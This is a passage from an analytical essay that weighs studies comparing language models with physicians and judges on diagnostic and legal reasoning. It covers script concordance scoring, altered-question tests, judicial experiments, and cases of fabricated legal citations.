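Models built for reasoning averaged 0.76 on this score, and the others averaged 0.67. Rao and colleagues say the score separates models more clearly than overall accuracy does. But a model with the same accuracy *a* on every type of question would score *a*², so accuracies of 81% and 90% become scores of 0.66 and 0.81. Most of the extra separation comes from this squaring, and the score ranks the models almost exactly as overall accuracy does.

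Rao and colleagues found that the models were better at naming the final diagnosis than at listing everything that deserved consideration. Their main conclusion is that clinicians keep uncertainty open, while models settle too early on one answer, but the study does not support either claim very well. No physicians took the test, and Rao and colleagues say that they did not design it for comparisons with people. A model can also fail an all-or-nothing question by listing too many conditions, so a failure does not always mean that it settled too early.

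### The emergency patients

Brodeur and colleagues tested o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians (fully qualified doctors) on the records of 76 patients at a Boston hospital. Each gave a list of diagnoses at triage (when staff first sort patients by urgency), after an emergency doctor had seen the patient, and at admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other attending physicians graded the lists without being told who had written them, and nearly always said they could not tell.

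| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages. At admission, o1 listed the right diagnosis for two more patients than the better-performing physician did.

According to allenlimd, this pattern shows that the model's advantage shrinks as information comes in. The gap did narrow, but that doesn't mean o1 made worse use of the new information, because it had fewer misses to correct than the physicians did. o1 missed 25 patients at triage and 14 at admission, which is 44% fewer. The two physicians reduced their misses by 53% and 39%.

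Both physicians were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. The two fields overlap a good deal, but an emergency specialist might have done better at triage, where o1's lead was largest. The physicians and o1 all worked from text alone, which was probably a greater disadvantage for the physicians, because doctors normally see how ill a patient looks and choose their own questions. The records also contained findings from questions and tests that other clinicians had chosen. The experiment shows that o1 could interpret those findings very well, but it didn't test whether o1 would have gathered them.

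In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey points out that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objects that the study doesn't analyse which patients o1 got wrong. A good average could hide errors concentrated among older patients, for example, or those with unusual symptoms.

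### Five experiments on written cases

The other five experiments mainly used o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, on cases that doctors had prepared for teaching or research. The hardest were 143 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case conferences, which researchers have used to test diagnostic software since the 1950s. o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 78% of them and put it first in 52%. It did slightly better on cases from before its training data ended (80%) than on later ones (74%). That difference could easily be due to chance, so remembering the cases probably doesn't explain most of its success.

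On 20 simulated patients, o1-preview's write-ups earned a perfect score 78 times out of 80, while attending physicians' earned one 28 times out of 80. The write-ups were graded on R-IDEA, a ten-point scale for how doctors document their reasoning. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that R-IDEA measures how well reasoning is written down, not whether the explanation actually led to the answer. Because the models' fluency was never in doubt, this is about the least informative of the results in which they outscored physicians.

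For the same simulated patients, the researchers also checked how many of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss appeared on the first list. o1-preview's median was 92%, which was not significantly higher than the figure for attending physicians, residents (doctors still training in a specialty) or GPT-4. This measure is the closest in the study to Rao and colleagues', because it looks at what else is on the list besides the correct answer. o1-preview is clearly better at finding the right diagnosis, but no one has shown that it is also better at listing the dangerous alternatives. Each group had only 16 to 18 responses, however, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

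The gap was largest on five cases about what to do next for a patient, where o1-preview scored 89%, GPT-4 42%, and physicians using conventional resources 34%. allenlimd objects that the marking scheme mostly adds points for each suitable item and rarely penalises unsuitable ones. One question about unexplained weight loss offers 19 points across 22 items, and a scan of the abdomen earns as much as asking whether the patient can afford food. A doctor who ordered only the three tests that matter would score badly here, as would the specialist who summed up a feverish patient's illness in one word. But longer answers can't fully explain o1-preview's lead, since GPT-4 could have listed just as many items.

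Six further cases, often called the landmark cases because they come from a well-known early study of diagnostic software, have never been made public. o1-preview had a median score of 97% on them, compared with 74% for physicians with conventional resources, 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-4 alone. None of o1-preview's advantages was statistically significant. Its estimated lead over physicians with conventional resources was 20 percentage points, but the data were compatible with anything from no lead to a lead of about 41 points, so the result is uncertain and doesn't show that the two performed equally well.

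In all of these experiments except the one on emergency patients, the physicians' results came from earlier studies. allenlimd argues that different graders and changes over time may account for some of the gaps between the physicians' scores and the model's. This is a serious objection to the widely quoted 89% and 34% figures. It doesn't affect the emergency results, because physicians and models worked on the same records and the same people graded both.

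### How far new evidence should change a diagnosis

The script concordance test directly measures whether a model revises its judgment by the right amount when given new information, which a good list of diagnoses doesn't show. Each item describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a new fact. For a diagnosis, for example, the examinee rates the fact's effect from −2 (it almost rules the diagnosis out) through 0 (it makes no difference) to +2 (it makes the diagnosis almost certain).

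There is no answer key in the usual sense. As Custers (2018), in *The script concordance test*, explains, examinees earn credit according to how many members of an expert panel chose the same answer. If *n*(*a*) panellists chose answer *a*, and *n*(max) chose the most popular answer, the credit is

*n*(*a*) / *n*(max).

Suppose six of ten panellists choose +1, three choose 0 and one chooses +2. An examinee who answers +1 earns a full point, one who answers 0 earns 3/6, or 0.5, and one who answers +2 earns 1/6, or about 0.17. The two negative answers earn nothing.

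McCoy and colleagues gave 750 items of this kind to ten models in 2025 and compared their scores with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the results. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. Three other reasoning models scored lower than GPT-4o: o1-preview (58.2%), DeepSeek-R1 (55.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (52.1%). Models matched or beat the students on several exams, but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians.

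The models' typical error was to overreact to new facts. Those trained for reasoning chose the ends of the scale too often, and even the best models tended to shift their assessment when the new fact should have made no difference. This fits the criticism that models do little to check their own reasoning, but it differs from the error of the trainees described earlier, who protected their first hypothesis against contrary evidence.

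A score of 67.8% doesn't mean that o3 was wrong about a third of the time. In the example above, a doctor who answers as the panel does would choose +1 with a chance of 60%, 0 with a chance of 30% and +2 with a chance of 10%. That doctor's expected score is

0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17 ≈ 0.77.

So a doctor with judgment exactly as good as the experts' would lose almost a quarter of the points on this item. Specialists' real scores are similar. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reports average scores of 77 for specialists, 71 for residents and 52 for students. Its items were different from McCoy and colleagues', so these scores can't be compared directly with o3's, but they show that the range between a student and a specialist is fairly narrow.

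### Agreement or good judgment

Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, say that close agreement with the panel is taken to mean that an examinee has made the best use of the information. That is a reasonable inference if the panel is right, but experts can share a mistake. Calculation is sometimes a better standard. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of having a disease, or odds of 1 to 4, and a positive test is five times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it. After a positive result, the odds become 5 to 4, a chance of about 56%. An examinee who works this out correctly would still lose points if most of the panel overestimated how much the result raises the chance of disease.

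Conversely, a model could learn to predict which answer doctors usually give and choose it every time, without weighing the evidence. It would earn full marks, outscoring the typical panellist. High scores on this test would therefore be weaker evidence of deep reasoning than one might expect, and low scores do not prove that reasoning is shallow.

Brodeur and colleagues' remaining experiment compared estimates of the chance of a disease, before and after a test result, with reference probabilities based on the medical literature. It used five cases that 553 clinicians had already answered. o1-preview's estimates were similar to GPT-4's and modestly better overall, and the clinicians' estimates varied much more than either model's. In a case about reduced blood flow to the heart, o1-preview's estimate after the test was much better than both GPT-4's and the clinicians'. Five cases are very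 few, but they give little evidence that models are worse than doctors at revising a probability when the standard is a reference probability rather than agreement.

The script concordance test has another problem that bears on the models' typical error. In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage showed that examinees could raise their scores drastically by never choosing the ends of the scale. Someone who answered 0 to every item would have beaten most of the people who used the scale as intended. By contrast, Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, calculated that random guessing would put an examinee two standard deviations below the average of real examinees.

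Some of the models' shortfall may therefore come from how they use the scale. If the panel favours +1, a model that answers +2 loses most of the credit even though it has understood what the fact means. McCoy and colleagues also found models answering +2 when the fact was irrelevant, which is a real mistake, but a total score does not separate such mistakes from differences in how the scale is used.

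For *ER-Reason*, Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025) wrote 787 items about 194 real emergency patients and tested models as recent as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each patient has three to five possible diagnoses, and the evidence arrives in stages. Agreement with physicians is scored 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it is what chance would produce. The score partly separates small disagreements from large ones, because a model loses only a quarter as much for being one step away on the scale as for answering +2 when physicians answered −2.

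On this measure GPT-5.2 scored 0.677 without extended reasoning and 0.676 with it. The best of the eight models, o4-mini, scored 0.691. Extended reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.5 significantly worse at keeping the diagnoses in the right order as evidence arrived. Newer models still didn't update quite as physicians do, and extended reasoning didn't help, which is surprising if their problem is a lack of deliberation.

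Physicians didn't agree with each other very closely either. Two emergency physicians who answered the items independently gave the same answer 52.6% of the time. Their final rankings of the diagnoses correlated at 0.77, while the best model's ranking correlated at 0.63 with the physicians' consensus. That suggests a real gap between models and specialists, though the consensus is rather uncertain because it comes from only two or three physicians per item.

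When Mehandru and colleagues gave the models a physician's explanation of each new finding, GPT-5.2's agreement rose from 0.677 to 0.795. They suggest that the models had the medical knowledge but had trouble structuring and updating their beliefs. They concede that the explanations may just have pointed to the relevant diagnosis. This seems likely to account for much of the increase, because one of their sample explanations explicitly identifies the least likely diagnosis.

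The models' accuracy also fell as the evidence on a patient accumulated. Mehandru and colleagues think that early mistakes carried over into later rankings. If so, showing the models all the evidence at once should have helped, but seven of the eight named the correct diagnosis less often that way. The instructions for the two conditions differed slightly, so this result doesn't rule out their explanation. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, o1 and both physicians instead improved at each stage.

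### Altered medical questions

Researchers have also altered medical questions to test whether models reason about them or recognise the answers. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from a standard multiple-choice exam and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. All six models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

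DeepSeek-R1 answered 63 of the original questions correctly and 57 of the new ones. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B, which isn't a reasoning model, fell from 55 to 29. Bedi and colleagues argue that the medicine was the same in both versions, so a model that reasoned through the original questions should have done as well on the new ones.

That isn't quite right. In the original exam, a student who is unsure can choose the option that seems best. After the change, the student has to rule out every remaining option, including any that would be acceptable if nothing better were available. Human test-takers would probably lose points too, but Bedi and colleagues didn't test any. Even so, a model that had worked out the correct treatment should usually detect that it was missing. Llama's large drop in score is hard to explain unless it relied partly on the familiar answer.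 DeepSeek-R1 still got 84% of the altered questions right, so its original score can't have depended mainly on recognising the answer.

In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) tested both physicians and language models on 100 questions, called mARC-QA. They wrote the questions to provoke the kind of fixation that makes chess players miss a better move. Each question contains a familiar cue and a reason not to follow it. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which would normally suggest a possible bleed in the brain, but the patient has no brain. GPT-4o still answered that a bleed was possible. In another, about blood pressure and an amputated limb, o1 answered that blood pressure can be measured on the forehead with special cuffs, which do not exist.

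Other traps are less bizarre. Some questions put a test result just past the usual threshold for treatment, then give a reason that threshold doesn't apply to this patient. About half of the questions include seeking more information as an option, and the familiar next step is sometimes wrong because something basic is still unknown. One question tests whether the examinee would first try to wake a patient who seems unconscious.

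Five physicians averaged 66% on Kim and colleagues' 100 questions. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 with 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50% each, and o1 with 48%. The physicians had two hours, or 72 seconds per question. Most of them were answering outside their specialties, so specialists might have done better, but probably not by much, because Kim and colleagues tried to write questions that required only knowledge a medical graduate should have.

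Most of the physicians were wrong on 20 of the questions. They averaged 36% on these and 73% on the rest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% on the same 20, which implies about 52% on the other 80, so the questions that most doctors missed were about as hard for it as the others. Selecting questions that doctors missed necessarily lowers the doctors' scores on them, but it doesn't explain why the model scored about the same on both sets. The doctors and this model were apparently misled by different questions, so a shared habit of thought is probably not the whole explanation.

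Kim and colleagues asked the models each question 15 times, varying the patient's age by a few days, and measured confidence by how consistent the answers were. By this measure, even the best models were overconfident. On the 20 questions that most doctors missed, DeepSeek-R1 was consistently wrong on eight and consistently right on nine.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to meet questions like these in practice, so the test can show how a model fails but not how often it would fail with real patients. It also cannot distinguish fixation from a lack of common sense about bodies, and the forehead cuff is at least as much a sign of a lack of common sense as of fixation.

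### Medical tests of newer models

Both altered-problem tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, and reasoning models have since become much better at other altered problems. Some later studies examine similar aspects of clinical reasoning with different questions.

In March and April 2026, Guo, Du and colleagues gave three models and two physicians 125 questions from China's licensing exam for prenatal ultrasound (*Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, 2026). The more senior physician, with over 15 years in the field, scored 90%, and the other scored 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok-4 and ChatGPT-5 scored between 84% and 86%. The differences in overall scores were not statistically significant.

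On 20 questions that describe a patient and ask for a judgment, the senior physician got 19 right, Grok-4 14, the less experienced physician 13, and the other two models 12 each. Guo and colleagues conclude that models have the knowledge but are not ready to reason on their own. That conclusion depends heavily on one physician's high score, since the less experienced physician did about as badly as the models. It also fits poorly with the results on 47 questions in linked sets, which add new facts about a case from one question to the next. Grok-4 got 96% of those right, the senior physician 94%, the other two models 89% and 91%, and the less experienced physician 77%. If the models were simply bad at integrating information about a patient, they should have had trouble with these questions too.

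Agents that work inside health records are still unreliable. In *PhysicianBench*, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues tested models on tasks such as retrieving a patient's results, assessing the risk and ordering treatment. GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of the tasks on a single attempt and 28.0% on all three attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, only about 10% of the tasks would have been completed all three times (0.463³), so the model could do some tasks dependably and others hardly at all. It is difficult to say how much of this comes from shallow reasoning without physicians' scores on the same tasks, and because an agent can also fail by not finding the right entry in the record.

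### Which kinds of shallowness the medical tests support

These studies provide almost no evidence that models can take only a few reasoning steps. A script concordance item requires a single judgment, and even a very difficult case may be solvable by recognition. The linked questions in Guo and colleagues' exam come closest to testing a longer process, and the models did well on them.

There is better evidence that models rely on surface cues, at least for those of 2024 and early 2025. mARC-QA is stronger evidence than Bedi and colleagues' test because physicians took it too. They scored 66%, so the difference between them and the models is one of degree. Bedi and colleagues' results also suggest that reasoning models are less affected, since the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini fell the least when "None of the other answers" became the correct choice.

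The models' most persistent weakness is in *self-checking*, specifically in judging how much a new fact should matter. McCoy and colleagues found this weakness, and Mehandru and colleagues found it again with different patients, different scoring and newer models. Training a model to reason did not reliably help in either study. The main doubt about these results is that both studies score models on agreement with doctors, who often disagree among themselves. Resolving that doubt would require many cases where the correct revision is known from patient data, like the five in Brodeur and colleagues' study.

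The studies provide little evidence about whether models have a *grasp of why*. A model that suspects a brain bleed when there is no brain seems not to connect the diagnosis with the body it describes, but a few striking examples can't show how common such failures are. Correct diagnoses from records don't settle the question either, because experts seldom need the underlying biology for routine cases. A test would have to change the cause of an illness while keeping its description nearly the same, then ask doctors and models what should be done differently.

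*Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study that will test self-checking more directly. The researchers will run six models with and without extended reasoning, and graders will score each model's reasoning, including how well it recognises uncertainty and possible bias. Medical students have already answered the first five cases, and a panel of experts will answer them too. The graders will judge only the reasoning a model writes down, so a model that writes convincingly about its doubts could score well without acting on them. The researchers expect results in winter 2027.

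## Models and lawyers on legal reasoning

A right answer on its own is worth less in law than in medicine. A doctor who makes the right diagnosis has helped the patient even if they can't explain how they reached it. But a judge has to give reasons, so that the losing side can contest them on appeal and other lawyers can work out what the decision means for their own clients.

### What depth means in law

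Lawyers have to find the rule that governs a dispute and work out which facts matter under it. They also have to decide whether earlier decisions apply and how to weigh open standards such as "reasonable".

Suppose a court once held a landlord liable after a tenant slipped on an icy staircase shared by several flats. The court's reason was that the landlord controlled the staircase. Now another tenant slips on icy steps and sues her landlord, but she rents a whole house and her lease makes her responsible for the steps. The court's reason doesn't apply to her because she controlled the steps herself, even though both disputes involve a landlord, a tenant, ice and a fall. A courier hit by a loose lamp in the lobby of a block of flats has an accident that looks nothing like the first tenant's, but he can rely on the precedent because the landlord controls the lobby.

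A model that found for the tenant because the facts look alike would be following surface cues. The commentator benrinker, drawing on Edward Levi's account of legal reasoning, points out that whether two cases are alike depends on which facts a lawyer treats as significant. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), which tests whether models can compare cases, defines a distinction as significant if and only if it can be emphasised and cannot be downplayed. The landlord will emphasise the lease, but will need a better answer if the tenant downplays it by showing that the ice came from a leaking gutter that only the landlord could repair.

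Open standards add a different difficulty. If the landlord had to clear the ice within a "reasonable" time, the court would have to weigh how long ago the storm ended and how hard the work was, and two careful judges could disagree. A test that accepts only one answer may therefore mark a well-reasoned answer wrong.

### Models in the judge's seat

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. A trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding war crimes by supplying the army that committed them. His appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Half the participants received a precedent that required this proof, and half received one that did not. The case materials also described the defendant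 either as a man who regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation or as one who mocked the tribunal. This difference should not have affected the legal question.

Posner and Saran's results imply roughly these rates of upholding the conviction:

| | Precedent supports conviction | Precedent supports reversal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% |
| Law students | 92% | 60% |
| Federal judges | 65% | 86% |

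The judges were less likely to uphold the conviction when the precedent supported it, though this may be chance in such a small group. They were more likely to uphold it when the defendant was unsympathetic, while sympathy had no noticeable effect on GPT-4o or the students. The groups differed most when the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. In that condition, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, as did about 91% of students but only about 40% of judges.

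Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning that it follows legal rules and disregards everything else. That is a little too strong, since GPT-4o still upheld most convictions when the precedent favoured overturning them. It also read only its own summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment, because the full documents were too long for it. Some newer models did respond to sympathy. Posner and Saran suggest that summarising may have removed the relevant details for GPT-4o, but by their own description those details were in the statement of facts and the briefs, which it received in full.

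Because a war crimes appeal is not typical of a judge's work, Posner and Saran (*Silicon Formalism*, 2026) repeated an experiment by Klerman and Spamann about a car accident. A driver had badly injured his passenger, and a court had put her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. The accident happened in one of these states, and both people lived in the other.

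The court's location determined which state's law applied. A court in Wyoming had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened, which is a firm rule. A court in South Dakota had to choose the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. That is an open standard, but the designers took it to mean the state where both people lived. By this measure, 61 federal judges followed the law 52% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs, as did Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

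The 52% somewhat understates the judges' performance, apparently because more of them received the harder South Dakota version. Weighting the two versions equally gives 61%, the average of about 77% under Wyoming's rule and 45% under South Dakota's standard.

This experiment resembles an altered-problem test, because moving the court changes the right answer while the accident stays the same. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 50% by always following South Dakota's standard and never Wyoming's rule. Because it always chose the state where both people lived, even its correct answers are poor evidence that it considered where the court was. GPT-5 could not have achieved its perfect score by always choosing the same state. It also seems unlikely to have relied on memory of the published experiment. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-5 where the materials came from, it could not identify the source, and several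 times it confidently credited the law professor Cass Sunstein, who had nothing to do with them.

The models have also become more consistent. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which older models decided which side should win hypothetical disputes. When the researchers repeated the questions word for word, some models changed their answers to as many as half of them.

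However, the accident case requires few steps. The model has to note where the court sits, apply that state's test and look up where the accident happened or where the two people lived. The briefs on both sides set out the law, so the model doesn't have to find it. The result is good evidence that GPT-5 can tell which facts matter under a given rule. It provides little evidence about whether GPT-5 could find the rule in a library of cases or build a long argument from it.

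### Whether strict rule-following is shallow

Posner doubts that the models' strictness makes them better judges. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of his April lecture, quotes him asking, "Would you want law students to be judges?" GPT-4o decided the war crimes case much as students did, so he and Saran conclude that it was probably a worse judge than the professionals.

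This argument is weak because students may be better than judges at applying an unfamiliar precedent within an hour, even if they lack other things a judge needs, such as experience of running a trial. Similarly, in the studies that Meehl reviewed, experienced clinicians often predicted no better than a simple formula, but this did not mean that the formula could do the rest of their work.

The judges in the accident experiment are easier to defend. Only 31% of them applied the cap on damages, although the designers' reading of the law called for it in 46% of their cases. Posner and Saran suspect many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind. If a rule produces a result its makers would not defend, a judge who departs from it may understand the law better than one who applies it.

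South Dakota's standard also leaves more room for judgment than the designers assumed. One judge applied Kansas law, although both people had lived in Nebraska, because the accident, the car rental and much of the medical treatment were in Kansas. That capped the plaintiff's damages, so the choice can't have come from a dislike of caps. Posner and Saran aren't sure it was wrong, and if it wasn't, the judges' 45% under the standard understates how well they did. Wyoming's rule doesn't leave that room, yet the judges still departed from it in almost a quarter of cases.

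Following a precedent is shallow if the reason behind it doesn't fit the new case and the judge fails to notice. Neither experiment tests for this directly, because each changes which rule applies without including a precedent that looks decisive but isn't, like the one about the staircase. So the models could be strict because they understand why the rule applies, or because they apply whatever rule is in the documents.

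In one of the prompts in *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o how five fictional judges with different philosophies would decide the appeal, and it sensibly predicted that they would disagree. But when they told GPT-4o to adopt each philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time. Asked to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks that policy and morality properly influence judges, it used policy arguments to defend the result that precedent required. This suggests that either GPT-4o could describe other ways of reasoning but not use them, or its training had made it stick to the law. But GPT-4o is an old model, and this prompt used only the version of the case in which it had always upheld the conviction.

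### The duty to give reasons

A judge who departs from a rule for a good reason should state the reason, since otherwise nobody can challenge it. The judges in these experiments mostly didn't. None of those in the war crimes case mentioned sympathy, though it influenced their decisions as a group. In the accident case, most opinions by both the judges and GPT-5 didn't mention how the cap would affect what the plaintiff received. If a judge finds the cap unjust but writes only about where people lived, the result may be wise, but the driver's lawyer couldn't challenge the actual reason on appeal. Three of the 31 judges in the war crimes case gave reasons that supported the opposite of their decision, which GPT-4o never did.

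Models have their own trouble with this duty. In his lecture, Posner said it wasn't clear that a model's stated reasons produced its decision, which fits the evidence that a chain of thought can leave out what influenced an answer. The reasons can also lack the detail needed to contest them. In one opinion that Posner and Saran reproduce, GPT-5 dismisses a Hawaii precedent as "distinguishable and not controlling" but never identifies the difference. The party that relied on the precedent would need to know what the difference was, just as the tenant on the icy steps would need to hear about the lease. The opinion was short, and GPT-5 might well have explained the difference if asked.

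Some legal scholars object to legal reasoning by models however accurate it is. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even a model that correctly predicted how a good judge would decide would be relying on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) calls a model's interpretation of a legal text "an attractive facade with nothing behind it". These objections concern what makes a decision legitimate, so better test scores can't answer them. But they give litigants little help in judging whether a particular argument is sound, since legitimacy depends on whether a judge or a model made the argument, regardless of how good it is.

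Disagreement among judges also has some value when the law is open, and models may reduce it. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to essay questions in Thai law. They agreed wherever the marking rules prescribed what to do. Where the rules did not cover a question of interpretation, one examiner took a different but coherent view from the other two, and 22 of the models graded close to the majority. Siding with the majority isn't a mistake, but if a third of examiners really hold the minority view, a panel of models would almost never express it.

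### Legal work with and without models

Most lawyers will use models to help with their work long before courts let models decide cases. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI assistance with legal work. GPT-4 made law students much faster at realistic tasks but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

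The next trial used a reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues gave 127 law students six tasks, such as drafting a contract or analysing a complaint (*AI-Powered Lawyering*, 2026, first appeared in 2025). Each student did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a research tool that retrieves legal sources and gives them to a model. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), o1-preview raised quality by about 10% to 28% on four of the tasks, and Vincent AI raised it by 8% to 15%. Both tools saved time on five of the six tasks.

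Much of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism, which are close to fluency, but o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three tasks. There was little sign that either tool made the work more accurate, except for o1-preview on a task that required students to focus on a single document, which gives the model less opportunity to invent anything. The trial measured students working with a tool, so it can't show how much of the added depth came from the model and how much from students having more time to think.

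Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports a later trial at Minnesota in which about 100 students wrote a legal memo in stages. Those who used AI to pull together the source materials did that stage 50% to 70% better than the others, and they still did better on the next stage, when nobody could use AI. Good preparation by a model apparently helped the students reason for themselves.

In the last stage, everyone revised their memo with AI. Weak drafts often improved, while strong ones sometimes got worse. The researchers think AI replaced careful thought in those cases. They may be right, but grades also involve luck, so the best drafts would tend to score lower the second time even without AI. No group revised unaided, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline AI caused.

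These trials used students, and comparisons with practising lawyers and professors give mixed results. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) hid a term from a contract and asked people and models to choose the right one. The term actually used in the contract is a better answer key than expert opinion. Lawyers were right nearly 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They did much better than students and the general public on contracts involving an artist and a contingency fee, and worse on one involving bottles. Where the models beat the lawyers, they only matched students and the general public. Legal training evidently doesn't help with every contract, so outperforming a lawyer doesn't always show deep legal reasoning.

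Models did better in a comparison with 16 law professors, described in Leodex's *Stanford Study*. In nearly 3,000 blind comparisons of answers to 40 contract law questions, graders preferred the models' answers about 75% of the time. That could partly reflect a preference for fluent answers. But graders also marked only 3.5% of the models' answers as potentially harmful, compared with 12.1% of the professors', a difference that is harder to attribute to style. As in an exam, though, the models were given the questions and didn't have to work out what to ask.

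### Invented citations

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Inventing a source is a different failure from reasoning badly, though many people take such episodes as proof that models can't reason about law. An argument can be sound or shallow whether or not the cases it cites exist.

In early tests, language models made up information extremely often. Posner and Saran cite a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues, in which models gave false information in response to 58% to 88% of legal queries. Companies then sold research tools that retrieve real documents before the model answers. Magesh and Surani (2025), in *Hallucination‐Free?*, tested leading versions of these tools, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives their error rates as 17% to 33%. The tools can still make errors because the model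 has to describe what the retrieved cases mean. If errors are independent, a lawyer who asks ten questions of a tool that is wrong 17% of the time has an 84% chance of getting at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.83^10).

Students also invent things without AI. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release from the company that makes Vincent AI, points out that students in the Schwarcz trial produced fewer hallucinations with its tool than without any AI. Students using o1-preview produced 11 in total, compared with 3 for those using Vincent AI. o1-preview therefore did more to deepen the analysis but was less reliable about sources, which is another reason to treat shallow analysis and invented sources as separate failures.

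Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI fabricated. It contained 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. The database covers only cases where a court noticed the problem and wrote about it, so the true number of such filings must be higher. The database also can't show whether models are getting better or worse, because more people now use them and more judges check.

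Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), but professionals make the same mistake. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor in England relied on an imaginary precedent, which apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search.

An invented case is hard to spot in a fluent brief because legal citations follow a strict format, and a model can fill in the parties' names, volume, page and year as easily for a case that doesn't exist as for a real one. A person who gives these details has usually looked the case up, so a busy reader tends to assume that somebody did. Checking whether the case exists takes minutes and little legal skill, and free software can do much of it.

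A misreading of a real case is much harder to catch. Charlotin's database has a separate label, "Misrepresented", for real material that a filing describes wrongly. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations in a brief but left in the false statements of law. Checking the brief's quotations against their sources would then no longer have exposed those statements.

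Suppose the tenant's lawyer asks a model for help and it cites the case of the shared staircase. A lookup would confirm that the case exists, that the citation is correct, and that the court held a landlord liable for a fall on icy stairs. But to see that the case doesn't help the tenant, someone has to read why the court ruled as it did and compare that reason with her lease.

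## When shallow reasoning makes a model unreliable in use

Shallow reasoning does little harm where answers are easy to check. If the proof checker Lean rejects every invalid proof, a model that proposes bad ones wastes little more than computing time. Catching a misread legal precedent, however, takes a lot of work. Shallow reasoning also matters less when new cases closely resemble old ones, because a surface cue that has accompanied the right answer thousands of times will probably do so again.

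Shallow reasoning is more dangerous when a case is unusual, when the model is as confident in its errors as in its correct answers, or when the answer reads so well that nobody checks it. These problems make one another worse, because readers most need a warning when a case is unusual, and they get no warning from a confident, well-written answer.

### Unusual cases

A model's average accuracy can hide how badly it does on unusual cases. Suppose a model gets 2% of routine cases wrong and 60% of unusual ones (these figures are invented). If one case in 20 is unusual, the model gets about 5% of all cases wrong, and more than half of its errors are on the unusual ones. A specialist clinic might adopt the model because of its 95% accuracy. But if 30% of the clinic's patients are unusual cases, the model's error rate there will be about 19%.

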